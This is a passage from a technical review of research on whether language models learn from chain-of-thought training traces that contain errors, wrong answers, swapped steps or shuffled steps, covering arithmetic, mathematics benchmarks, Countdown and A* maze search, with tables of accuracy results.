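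The general result in *CoT Information* covers both situations. Altabaa and colleagues replace $I(\varepsilon)$ with a gap, which is the smallest amount by which a rule with bad answers does worse on traces than the best-fitting rule. The number of examples needed grows as one over the square of this gap. The gap is 0.45 in the case of scattered errors. It can also be zero, as when no candidate rule can reproduce any of the traces and all rules therefore fit them equally badly. A student that minimizes mismatches might then choose any rule, and training on the answers alone would be better.

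The 2026 paper on bagging includes a guarantee for students of an imperfect teacher. If the teacher's trace is wrong on a share $\eta$ of problems, a student that minimizes mismatches with the teacher's traces is wrong on a share of at most $5\eta$, plus a term that shrinks as the number of problems grows. With unlimited data, the factor would be 2. The true rule disagrees with the teacher on a share $\eta$, so the best-fitting student disagrees with the teacher on no more than $\eta$ and with the true rule on at most $2\eta$. The factor of 5 allows for finite samples. With enough problems, a teacher that is wrong on 2% of them produces a student that is wrong on at most about 10%, but for a teacher that is wrong on 20%, the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. The bound does not fall to zero with more data because it allows for systematic errors.

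These learners count a trace as wholly wrong if any token is wrong. Fine-tuning scores each token separately, so it can still learn from the 49 good steps around a bad one. But it can go wrong when no setting of the student's parameters reproduces the teacher's behavior exactly, a case Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) analyzed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Even if some setting would come close, training on next tokens may settle on a much worse one, whose squared distance from the teacher grows in proportion to the length of the trace. Every objective that adds up losses token by token has this problem. A statistical method can avoid it, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

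Rohatgi and colleagues measure success by how well the student imitates the teacher, errors included. Their result therefore applies to errors only when the errors make the traces too irregular for the student to model. In that case, ordinary training may fail to learn from the traces even if they contain enough information.

### Local and inherited errors in arithmetic

Havrilla and Iyer had already measured how much static (local) and dynamic (inherited) noise fine-tuning can tolerate in practice. They generated traces by running programs that add, subtract, multiply, divide and find the median of a list. An addition trace lists each pair of digits, their sum and the carry. They fine-tuned Pythia-410m, an open model with 410 million parameters, on 20,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 new ones. The problems had up to 10 digits for addition and subtraction, up to 5 digits for multiplication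 and division, and up to 10 numbers for medians.

They varied both the share of examples with noise and the amount of noise in each, but never altered the problem itself. With local noise, addition accuracy stayed perfect even when 70% of the digits in the traces were replaced with random ones. It failed completely only when 90% of the digits in every example were noisy. Models trained on answers alone were far more sensitive to noise, and their accuracy fell roughly in line with the share of corrupted examples.

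The result for addition is less surprising given how often the correct digit survives the noise. If each corrupted digit is replaced at random by one of the other nine, then at 70% noise the correct digit still appears 30% of the time and each wrong digit only about 8%. At 90% noise, all ten digits are equally common, so the correct one can no longer be identified. These frequencies don't fully explain the result, because the model must also predict each digit from earlier digits that are themselves corrupted. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that the model draws on several earlier steps at once and so depends little on any one of them. Models also need few clean traces to learn addition, reaching perfect accuracy with 1,000 examples.

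Tasks with harder steps tolerated less noise. Accuracy at finding medians held up at 25% digit noise but dropped toward one half at higher levels when every example was noisy. The model could still pick the middle number from an odd-length list but often failed to average the two middle numbers of an even-length list. In multiplication and division, most failures came from additions and subtractions whose intermediate steps were missing from the traces. A student can correct a noisy step more easily if the step is small.

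When every addition example had lines deleted at random, accuracy was lowest, at 60%, with three quarters of the lines gone. It recovered to 91% when only the answer remained. Incomplete traces were thus worse than none, which Havrilla and Iyer attribute to the great variety of forms they took. Theory supports the idea that variety alone can be harmful. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) proves that a small, well-filtered set of traces in one style can make learning efficient, while even a very large mixture of styles may remain computationally hard to learn from.

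Inherited noise was harmful at lower rates. Accuracy collapsed on every task when each new number in the computation had more than a 50% chance of being corrupted. Above 30%, on the median task, the model could not reliably learn how to halve a number or even when to do so.

At the same percentage, inherited noise corrupts more of a trace than local noise does. In a chain of ten numbers, each computed from the one before, local noise of 30% leaves the tenth number right in 70% of traces. With inherited noise of 30%, the tenth number is right in only about 3% of traces, because an error in any of the ten makes it wrong. Inherited noise also made some traces much longer, which may account for part of the harm.

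Even so, a trace with an inherited error can still show the method, as in the pens example, but it loses the connection between the problem and its right answer. If such errors are rare, most traces keep that connection, so a collapse at high noise rates does not imply that every solution with a wrong answer is useless. Havrilla and Iyer recommend removing examples with a lot of inherited noise and worrying less about moderate local noise.

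They found that noisy traces did much more harm as demonstrations in a prompt. GPT-4's accuracy on addition fell steadily to zero as the share of demonstrations with corrupted digits rose, and inherited noise ruined its performance even at a low share. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) reports a similar weakness in base-9 arithmetic, where one inaccurate thought cut accuracy from 46.4% to 34.8% and six cut it to 6.2%. A prompt contains few examples, so errors are unlikely to average out.

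### Repairing a step or bypassing it

Later experiments support the finding that fine-tuning tolerates local errors, at least at modest rates. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), corrupting 5%, 10% or 20% of the reasoning steps caused no significant loss of accuracy in Qwen3-4B, a model about ten times the size of Pythia-410m. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to combine two facts that share an entity. It also tolerated limited noise in the steps, although their theoretical bound on its error rises with the noise.

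However, good answers do not prove that the student recovered the information in the steps. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small models on problems such as 2 × 9 − 19, with 18 − 19 as the intermediate step and 96 as the answer, because the arithmetic wraps around at 97. In some examples they replaced the 18 with a random number but kept the correct answer. After training, they changed the intermediate number and checked whether the model's answer changed with it.

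With little noise, the model used the written step. Above a critical noise level, it mostly ignored the step and computed its answer directly from the problem. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward simple rules. Finishing 18 − 19 takes one operation and starting again from the problem takes two, so the model relies on the written step until noise causes too many errors. When they made the original problem harder, the model kept using the step at higher noise levels. A student model can therefore answer correctly despite local errors either by learning to write the right step or by learning to do without it, and answer accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two.

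Sometimes neither is possible. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on strings of bits with random flips. They often failed to learn the true rule because a simpler rule predicted the noisy data better. Rules that depend on many bits are especially vulnerable. If a step depends on whether the number of ones among ten earlier bits is odd or even, and noise flips each bit 10% of the time, the noisy bits give the right result only about 55% of the time.

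A student can recover the information in a set of steps when errors are scattered and it can still work out the right step from the problem or from other steps. When inherited errors are frequent, the steps no longer lead from the problem to the answer, though individual operations may still be correct. Systematic errors are the hardest to undo, because the student cannot tell a mistake the teacher makes consistently from the rule it is supposed to learn.

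## Training on solutions that end in a wrong answer

Developers who collect a teacher's solutions as training data usually discard the ones with wrong answers. Several groups have trained models only on such solutions and found large gains, often close to those from solutions with right answers. The arithmetic experiments seem to support discarding wrong solutions, since errors that spread through a trace did far more damage than errors confined to one step. But the wrong solutions may contain enough correct steps to teach the student, or the student may learn the form of reasoning from them and rely on knowledge it already has.

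### Invalid examples in prompts

The earliest evidence came from prompting, where a developer shows a model a few worked examples and leaves its parameters unchanged. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the reasoning in every example so that it no longer supported the answer. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The invalid version subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the right answer of 39.

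A version of InstructGPT with 175 billion parameters solved 15.4% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, when the examples showed only answers. It solved 48.5% when the examples included valid reasoning and 39.5% when the reasoning was invalid, so the invalid examples kept 73% of the gain over answers alone. Accuracy fell to 23.1% when the parts of the reasoning were in random order, and to 11.0%, below the answer-only result, when the reasoning was about unrelated numbers and situations.

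When the model's answers were right, its own steps were almost always valid, so it had not copied the bad logic in the examples. Wang, Min and colleagues concluded that it had learned to reason during pretraining, and that the examples mainly showed it what a solution should look like. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports a similar pattern on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult tasks. Examples with invalid reasoning worked almost as well there as valid ones, and better than examples with answers alone.

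Models do sometimes follow the details of an example, however. In Havrilla and Iyer's tests, corrupted digits in addition examples ruined GPT-4's accuracy, perhaps because those examples spelled out a procedure for the model to follow exactly. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes newer reasoning models that copy steps, and sometimes the conclusion, from an example that only resembles the problem. Fine-tuning might make this copying worse, because it trains the student to reproduce each token.

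### Wrong answers as the only training data

To test this directly, Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B solve 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each without its extended thinking mode. A program checked the final answers and found 22,222 right and 25,778 wrong. They then fine-tuned separate copies of each student model on the right-answer and wrong-answer solutions.

They used two losses. The standard one sums $-\log p$ over the target tokens, where $p$ is the probability the student assigns to each token, so a slight increase in $p$ lowers the loss 50 times as much at 0.01 as at 0.5. The other sums $-p$, so the same increase lowers the loss equally at any $p$, and tokens with very low $p$ have less influence than under the standard loss.

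The study used six starting models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and this comparison used four of them. The table gives their average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Untrained | Right-answer traces, $-\log p$ | Wrong-answer traces, $-\log p$ | Right-answer traces, $-p$ | Wrong-answer traces, $-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% | 30.7% | 30.5% |
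| Qwen3-4B | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% | 44.1% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% | 29.6% | 29.0% |

Overall, students trained on wrong-answer traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right-answer traces. This ratio overstates the effect of the training, since Qwen3-4B would score 45% on the same measure with no training. It is more informative to compare the gains in accuracy, and students trained on wrong-answer traces achieved 94.7% of the gain from right-answer traces. The lowest share was 79%, for Llama with the standard loss.

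The pattern held on tests of science, general knowledge and programming, where the two kinds of training differed by about one percentage point on average. It also held with a different teacher, Google's open model Gemma3-12B. Qwen3-4B scored 38.5% when trained on Gemma's traces with right answers and 38.4% when trained on those with wrong ones. The gap was slightly larger with much longer traces from Qwen3-4B's thinking mode, at 46.5% against 44.4%.

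Harder problems made up more of the wrong-answer set than of the right-answer set. If the teacher solved a problem once in 16 attempts, for example, that problem contributed 15 wrong traces and one right one. The wrong-answer set was also 16% larger. Either difference could have offset some of the harm from the errors.

Yu and colleagues also tested students on the problems used in training. Qwen3-4B scored 13.1% before training, 34.6% after training on wrong-answer traces, and 36.4% after training on right-answer traces instead. A student that had memorized the teacher's wrong answers should have got worse at these problems, so Qwen3-4B evidently learned something more general than those answers. Memorizing may also have been difficult, because a teacher that fails a problem several times can give a different wrong answer each time.

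Wrong-answer traces were most useful as a supplement to a small set of right-answer traces, and they helped less as that set grew. Qwen3-1.7B reached 20.4% after training on 512 right-answer traces, and 26.4% when Yu and colleagues added five wrong-answer traces for each right one. The mixture also gave the student six times as many examples, and so about six times as many training steps. The experiment therefore shows that adding wrong-answer traces is better than adding nothing, but it doesn't compare them with the same amount of extra training on the original 512.

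Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, found that whether right-answer or wrong-answer traces train a better student can depend on the test. They trained five students on mathematics traces from Qwen3-8B. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 53.5% on mathematics after training on either kind of trace, but on general reasoning it scored 51.4% after right-answer traces and 66.2% after wrong-answer ones. For a student twice the size, wrong-answer traces lowered the mathematics score by 4.5 points but raised the general reasoning score by 10. They attribute the gain in general reasoning partly to regularization, because wrong solutions vary more and are harder to overfit.

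### Human solutions and harder tasks

Chandra and colleagues added human-written solutions to the comparison. They used four tasks: MATH, a set of competition problems; GSM8K; MBPP, a set of short programming exercises; and Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Gemma-2-27B wrote the right-answer and wrong-answer traces. The table gives each student's best accuracy during training and the untrained student's accuracy with four worked examples in its prompt.

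| Task | Student | Untrained, four examples | Human solutions | Right-answer traces | Wrong-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 19% | 22% | 23% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 25% | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | – | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 40% | 49% | 43% |
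| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | 6% | – | 36% | 16% |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | – | 38% | 21% |

Training on wrong-answer traces gave a higher best score than training on human solutions in every row where both appear. Some of these margins are unreliable, because a best score can be due to luck. Llama's average over all its MATH runs was 17% with human solutions and 15% with wrong-answer traces. The GSM8K results are more convincing, with margins of 11 and 20 points, though each of those training sets had only 594 solutions.

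Human solutions differ from the teacher's in style and detail as well as correctness, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of correctness. Comparing correct and incorrect traces from the same teacher is fairer. In that comparison, correctness made little difference on GSM8K, mattered somewhat on MBPP, and roughly doubled the score on Countdown.

### How many steps are wrong

A solution with a wrong final answer contains at least one error, but most of its steps may still be correct. Yu and colleagues' teacher answered correctly 46% of the time. Suppose that each of its solutions had 30 steps, that errors occurred independently, and that any error made the final answer wrong. Each step would then be correct about 97.5% of the time, since $0.975^{30} \approx 0.47$. The solutions with wrong answers would contain about 1.4 wrong steps on average, so over 95% of their steps would be correct.

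Real errors are not independent, and a teacher that misunderstands a problem may go wrong from the first line. But Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong-answer traces were nearly correct. In one, the teacher had to multiply a long row of fractions in which neighboring terms cancel. It canceled them correctly but started from the second term, so it answered 503/2 instead of 502.

A right answer is also an unreliable sign of sound reasoning. Chandra and colleagues give the example of a student who must choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. There are 3 programs with both mathematics courses, 3 with algebra alone and 3 with geometry alone, or 9 in total. One trace reached 9 by counting the 3 programs with both mathematics courses three times. Another used a better method, dividing the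 problem into the correct cases, but took the number of ways to choose two courses from three as 6 instead of 3, and so reached 15.

Chandra and colleagues hand-checked ten wrong-answer traces and ten right-answer traces from each of two teachers. Among the wrong-answer traces, 6 of 10 from one teacher and 7 of 10 from the other had only minor problems. Among the right-answer traces, 4 of 10 and 2 of 10 had wrong reasoning. These samples are too small for precise rates, but they suggest that the two training sets differ much less than their labels imply.

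The reasoning in a wrong-answer trace may sometimes be sound. Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors in their 3,660 wrong-answer mathematics traces. It put 2,599 in the category "Evaluation System" and 195 in "Logical". The name "Evaluation System" suggests a problem with the grading or the expected answer. If so, most of the reasoning the students learned from in that experiment may have been sound. On general-knowledge questions, however, Gemini labeled nearly half of the errors logical.

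### When almost every step is bad

To find out what happens when no correct steps survive, Chandra and colleagues asked Gemma-2-27B to write completely flawed solutions. One problem states that 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade and asks how many lemons are needed for 4 gallons. The flawed solution correctly divides 24 by 32, but then multiplies by the square root of 24 and by 4, divides by the cube root of 4, and answers 9.26 instead of 3. The solution is tidy and its arithmetic is accurate, but the method makes no sense.

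They mixed these solutions with right-answer traces and trained Gemma-2-2B on the result. Accuracy on MATH fell from 23% with no flawed solutions to 18% when they made up a quarter of the data, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when every solution was flawed. Before this training, the model scored 12% without examples in its prompt, so training only on flawed solutions made it worse by about 20 problems on a test of 500.

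The student scored 19% after training on ordinary wrong-answer traces, 11 points higher than after training on fully flawed ones. Both kinds of trace came from the same teacher, had a similar form, and were about equally easy for the student to predict at the start of training, with losses of 0.58 and 0.59. The difference therefore probably comes mostly from the quality of the steps, which is strong evidence that their content matters.

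The gain from ordinary wrong-answer traces may not come entirely from their correct steps. Absurd steps can do harm of their own by teaching the student to write more of them, so the 8% could combine a benefit from form with a larger loss from copying nonsense. The experiment does show that good form can't compensate for methods that are bad throughout. The solutions were also deliberately flawed, and a teacher trying to solve a problem would seldom insert square roots for no reason.

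### Changing the content or the order

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, altered the content and the order of reasoning steps separately. They first trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct-answer traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model. These traces are long and include checks, changes of plan and second thoughts. For the wrong-answer condition, they instead used the same number of traces that ended in a wrong answer. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

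| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 56.7% |
| Right-answer traces | 66.3% |
| Wrong-answer traces | 63.1% |
| Half of all digits random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| All phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| One third of steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| Two thirds of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
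| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |

Li, Cao and colleagues emphasize that training on wrong-answer traces instead of right-answer ones reduced the gain by only 3.2 points. But the gain from right-answer traces was only 9.6 points, so the wrong-answer traces lost a third of it. The 3.2-point estimate is also uncertain, because one of the four benchmarks, the 2024 AIME competition, has just 30 problems, and three of them account for about 2.5 of the 3.2 points.

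In the table, students tolerated many random wrong digits, but shuffling all the steps eliminated the gain. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that structure matters and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact.

The first half of this conclusion is better supported than the second. As in the addition experiments, the correct digit is still the most common one when 70% of digits are random, so the student can recover it. When every digit was random, the student had no way to infer the correct one, so it learned to write meaningless numbers and lost nearly all the skill it had started with.

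Shuffling also changes more than form. If "12 − 5 = 7" comes before "3 × 4 = 12", the trace uses the 12 before calculating it, and the subtraction no longer follows from the multiplication. Students trained on shuffled traces referred to cases and calculations they had never introduced, and over 92% of their responses opened with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait". They had learned to use these phrases without the reasoning that makes them useful. The order of steps shows which facts support which conclusions, so anyone who thinks correct content matters would also expect shuffling to hurt performance.

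The shuffled traces still ended with a correct write-up of the solution, because the shuffling changed only the thinking before it. Training on that write-up alone left the student below its starting accuracy, so correct content was not enough for this student either. Something in the longer traces helped, and wrong answers reduced that benefit much less than shuffling did.

### Habits before reinforcement learning

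The benefit could come from a set of habits. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied four: checking a result, abandoning a failing approach (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. They compared two models of similar size. After the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of games and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Qwen checked and backtracked from the start, while Llama rarely did.

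The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve Countdown games while displaying chosen habits, and fine-tuned the students on 1,000 of its solutions before reinforcement learning. With this fine-tuning, Llama matched Qwen. It did just as well when all the solutions were wrong but still showed the habits. Fine-tuning on placeholder tokens of the same length left Llama at 30–35%, so longer outputs alone did not produce the gain.

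This is some of the best evidence that form can matter more than correctness, but it concerns training on wrong solutions as preparation for reinforcement learning. The wrong solutions only needed to get useful behavior started, because the reinforcement learning rewarded right answers and so could strengthen a habit where it worked and weaken it where it didn't. When all four habits were present, it increased checking and backtracking and reduced the other two.

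Chandra and colleagues' Countdown students had no such second stage, which may explain why they did only about half as well when trained on wrong-answer traces as on right-answer ones. In one wrong-answer trace, the teacher has to make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86. It writes 63 − 6 = 57, although it has no 6, and finishes with an expression equal to 31. A student that imitates this learns to stop without a solution. In Gandhi and colleagues' setup, such an attempt would earn no reward for its answer.

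A failed search can still contain correct steps. For example, "8 × 35 is 280, which is too high" is true, and rejecting that path is sensible. Wrong Countdown solutions with good habits may therefore also contain many good steps, so the experiment does not fully separate the two explanations. It also covers only one game. To broaden the result, Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical text rewritten to contain the four habits. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning, while a version trained on similar text without the habits improved little. This second experiment tested the habits on broader material, but it did not use deliberately wrong solutions.

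### What the student already knows

If fine-tuning mostly teaches a student to use knowledge it already has, training on problems it can already solve should work nearly as well as training on new ones. To test this, Yu and colleagues selected problems that a student had answered correctly at least seven times out of eight, which left 444 problems for Qwen3-8B and 643 for Qwen3-14B. They collected enough traces per problem to match the amount of data in the main experiment. The students improved on the benchmarks about as much as they did after training on 3,000 random problems. The number of different problems also made little difference. With the total amount of data held roughly constant, Qwen3-4B averaged 43.8% accuracy whether it trained on right-answer traces for 500 problems or for 16,000.

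Results over repeated attempts were similar. Before training, Qwen3-4B was right on 19.1% of single attempts and solved 62.8% of problems at least once in 16 attempts. Training on right-answer traces with the $-p$ loss raised single-attempt accuracy to 44.1% but left the 16-attempt figure at 62.5%, so the model became much more reliable without solving a wider range of problems. Training with the standard loss raised the 16-attempt figure to 69.6% on right-answer traces and 69.5% on wrong-answer traces.

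Li, Cao and colleagues found the same connection in other students. On a benchmark of olympiad problems, fine-tuning helped a student about as much as giving it 2 to 16 attempts and using the known answer to choose the best. Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 10% of these problems even with eight attempts, and it gained little from fine-tuning. Adjusting fewer than 5% of the student's parameters gave similar accuracy, which suggests that the training did not need to store much new knowledge.

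These results help explain why errors do so little damage. If students learn few new mathematical facts from traces with right answers, they would also learn few false ones from traces with wrong answers. The results also help explain why it mattered more in Countdown whether the steps succeeded. None of Chandra and colleagues' students solved any Countdown games without examples, so they had more to learn from the steps.

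Strong pretraining also limits how widely the wrong-answer results apply. The Qwen models in these experiments had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics. Chandra and colleagues' smallest student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, solved 53% of MATH problems before fine-tuning and between 52% and 56% afterward, whichever set it trained on. When neither right nor wrong answers have much effect, comparing them is unlikely to show a difference. The solved-problem experiment is also limited because it used only right-answer traces. A student may still learn something from a problem it can already solve, such as a more reliable method.

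### Closeness to the student's style

Chandra and colleagues suggest another reason why training on the teacher's wrong solutions can work better than training on correct human ones. A student may learn more easily from text that resembles its own output. When training on MATH began, Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.57 to 0.58 on the teacher's, so the teacher's wording was easier for it to predict.

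As a test of this idea, Gemma-2-27B paraphrased the human solutions without adding details. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised accuracy on MATH from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B reached 34% when trained on the teacher's own right-answer traces, so its best results came from correct human solutions reworded in a model's style.

However, the paraphrases did not bring the text much closer by the researchers' own measure, perplexity, which is lower when a text is easier for a model to predict. It fell by only 3%. Paraphrasing may have helped in other ways. In the published example, the paraphrase ends with a standard line stating the final answer, which the human solution lacks. A student model that learns to end this way could score better because the grading program finds its answer more often.

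Two other results fit the idea that a solution's source and style can matter more than its correctness. Both groups also trained students on short solutions from a public collection called NuminaMath-CoT. Li, Cao and colleagues' student fell from 56.7% to 43.8%. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-4B rose only from 19.1% to 22.8% with the standard loss, well below the 43.2% it reached with the teacher's wrong-answer traces. With the $-p$ loss, which gives unlikely tokens less influence, it reached 37.4% using the same short solutions. The standard loss may therefore have caused much of the problem by forcing the student to imitate wording to which it assigned low probability.

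Ease of prediction is still a poor guide to which traces will help most. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, had DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b solve the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems and kept only the solutions with right answers. Students fitted the DeepSeek traces more closely, with a final loss of 0.2 to 0.3, compared with about 0.6 on the gpt-oss traces. But the gpt-oss traces produced better students in all four cases. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 50.5% after training on the gpt-oss traces and 29.5% after training on the DeepSeek traces.

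Li, Xi and colleagues attribute the difference to how the teachers reason. The DeepSeek traces often jump to a new idea before finishing the last one, and the students learned to do the same and got stuck in side branches. Removing the DeepSeek traces with the most branching raised the students' average accuracy by up to 3.6 points. Deleting random steps badly hurt students trained on gpt-oss traces but had little effect on those trained on DeepSeek traces, whose steps were more often redundant. The form of reasoning can therefore make a large difference even when every answer is right, and students learn an inefficient form as readily as a good one.

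These findings do not directly contradict Chandra and colleagues, who measured loss at the start of training. A long, repetitive trace also contains many easy tokens, which lower its average loss without making its reasoning familiar to the student. Chandra and colleagues call loss and perplexity indirect measures of closeness. Style is less of a problem when comparing right and wrong answers from one teacher, but the two sets may also be similar in correctness, which weakens the comparison.

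### Separating the two explanations

The evidence best fits a combination of the two explanations. Students that have already learned a lot of mathematics gain mainly by organizing what they know into longer and more careful solutions, and traces with wrong answers can teach this. The correct steps in those traces keep the training from doing harm. This explains why ordinary wrong answers lower performance only slightly, why wrong answers on Countdown lower it more, and why fully flawed solutions do damage. If this is right, wrong-answer traces will be less useful when the teacher is weak or the subject is new to the student, because more of the steps will be wrong and the student will be less able to correct them.

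A direct test of whether the gain came from form or from correct content would require grades for individual steps. An experimenter could train students on traces of equal length from one teacher, on the same problems, and vary only the share of wrong steps. As that share rises, accuracy should fall steadily if the gain came from correct content, but stay nearly level until the student starts to copy the errors if it came from form. The experiment would also need a baseline student trained only on final answers.

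The students' own steps also need grading. Yu et al. and Chandra et al. judged their students by final answers or by whether the students' programs ran correctly, so students trained on wrong-answer traces might have written more invalid steps without losing accuracy.

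## Training on steps that belong to another problem or are scrambled

Traces with wrong answers still contain most of a solution's correct steps, so they can't show whether a student model needs correct steps. Swapped traces, which solve a different problem, and scrambled traces test this more severely. Li, Cao and colleagues trained a student on steps from other problems, and its accuracy fell well below where it started. But the student could already reason well, so the training may just have damaged that ability. Two groups have since trained models from scratch on tasks where a program can check every step, and they got opposite results for swapped traces.

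### Search traces in mazes

Valmeekam and colleagues used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The model is given the positions of the start, the goal and the walls, and must output a legal path. The training traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of open cells, which it has reached but not yet explored. It scores each one by adding the number of moves taken to reach it to an estimate of the moves remaining, which is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. It then closes the cell with the lowest total, opens that cell's free neighbors, and repeats until it closes the goal.

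Each step in the trace records one of these operations. Suppose the start is at (2, 2) and the goal is at (5, 6), so the first estimate is 3 + 4 = 7. Going to (3, 2) takes one move and leaves an estimate of 6, so the total is still 7. The trace records this as "create 3 2 c1 c6". Going the other way, to (1, 2), gives a total of 1 + 8 = 9, so A\* will explore that cell later, if at all.

The checker replays the trace while keeping its own lists of open and closed cells. It rejects a trace that enters a wall, closes a cell it never opened, jumps to a cell that isn't adjacent, or stops before closing the goal. It also rejects a trace if the path in the answer differs from the path the search found.

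The students had about 380 million parameters, started from random values and trained on 500,000 mazes. Some trained on Wilson mazes, which have no loops and are named after the algorithm that generates them. Others trained on grids with randomly placed walls, where several routes may reach the goal. The tests also included two other loop-free types, Kruskal and depth-first, and caves dug by a random walk. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test mazes of each type that each student solved.

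| Training mazes | Training traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None (answers only) | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

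Swapped traces helped slightly more than correct ones on Wilson mazes, even though the student trained on them never wrote a valid trace. Its traces described searches through a different maze, and in about nine in ten the first error was entering a wall or closing a cell that had never been opened. The advantage of swapped traces was much larger for students trained on mazes with random walls. That larger advantage persisted when Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the training from different starting parameters, with 86.8% for swapped traces and 64.9% for correct ones.

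Students trained on correct traces may have done worse partly because correct traces are harder to write. A student that has learned to search must search for thousands of tokens before it answers, and many responses reached the 32,000-token limit without a solution. A student trained on swapped traces only has to write something that resembles a search. Across the five maze types, the checker could not parse 36% of the traces from the Wilson student trained on correct traces and 10% of those from the one trained on swapped traces.

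### Mixed traces and reinforcement learning

Valmeekam and colleagues also varied the share of swapped traces in a smaller set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. As that share rose, accuracy fell at first, then recovered until models trained on fully swapped traces matched or beat those trained on fully correct ones. They conclude that the consistency of the traces matters more than their correctness.

A mixture may be worse than either extreme because it splits the training between two methods. A correct A\* trace contains the answer, so a student trained on correct traces can take the path from what it has written, while a student trained on swapped traces must work out the path from the maze itself. Wang, Alazali and Zhong saw a similar division in small arithmetic models, which used a written step until too many of the training steps were false and then learned to bypass it.

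The researchers then continued training with reinforcement learning on 10,000 new mazes. In this table, validity is the share of correct answers that came with a valid trace. Each student's test mazes are the same type as its training mazes.

| Student | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Validity before | Validity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
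| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Small Wilson set, a quarter swapped | 64.7% | 82.5% | 84.9% | 91.9% |
| Small Wilson set, half swapped | 61.8% | 87.9% | 81.2% | 73.6% |
| Small Wilson set, three quarters swapped | 60.0% | 91.2% | 30.3% | 13.2% |

Accuracy rose in every case, while validity rose in some cases and fell in others. A reward for reaching the goal does not train a student to correct its trace unless the trace affects the path. Among the students with mixed traces, those with more swapped traces started lower and finished higher.

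Reinforcement learning also made up for bad steps in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, which used school mathematics problems written in ordinary language. A model with 1 billion parameters solved 43.6% of problems in at least one of two attempts after fine-tuning on correct solutions, and 13.8% when every solution had corrupted steps, a corrupted answer or both. After reinforcement learning, both versions solved about 60%. Fine-tuning on eight false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, led to 69.3% after reinforcement learning, against 35.0% for reinforcement learning alone. The false sums taught the model how to lay out its work, and the reward for right answers produced the rest of the gain. Eight correct sums led to only 60.9%, so differences between such small training sets are probably noisy.

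### School mathematics

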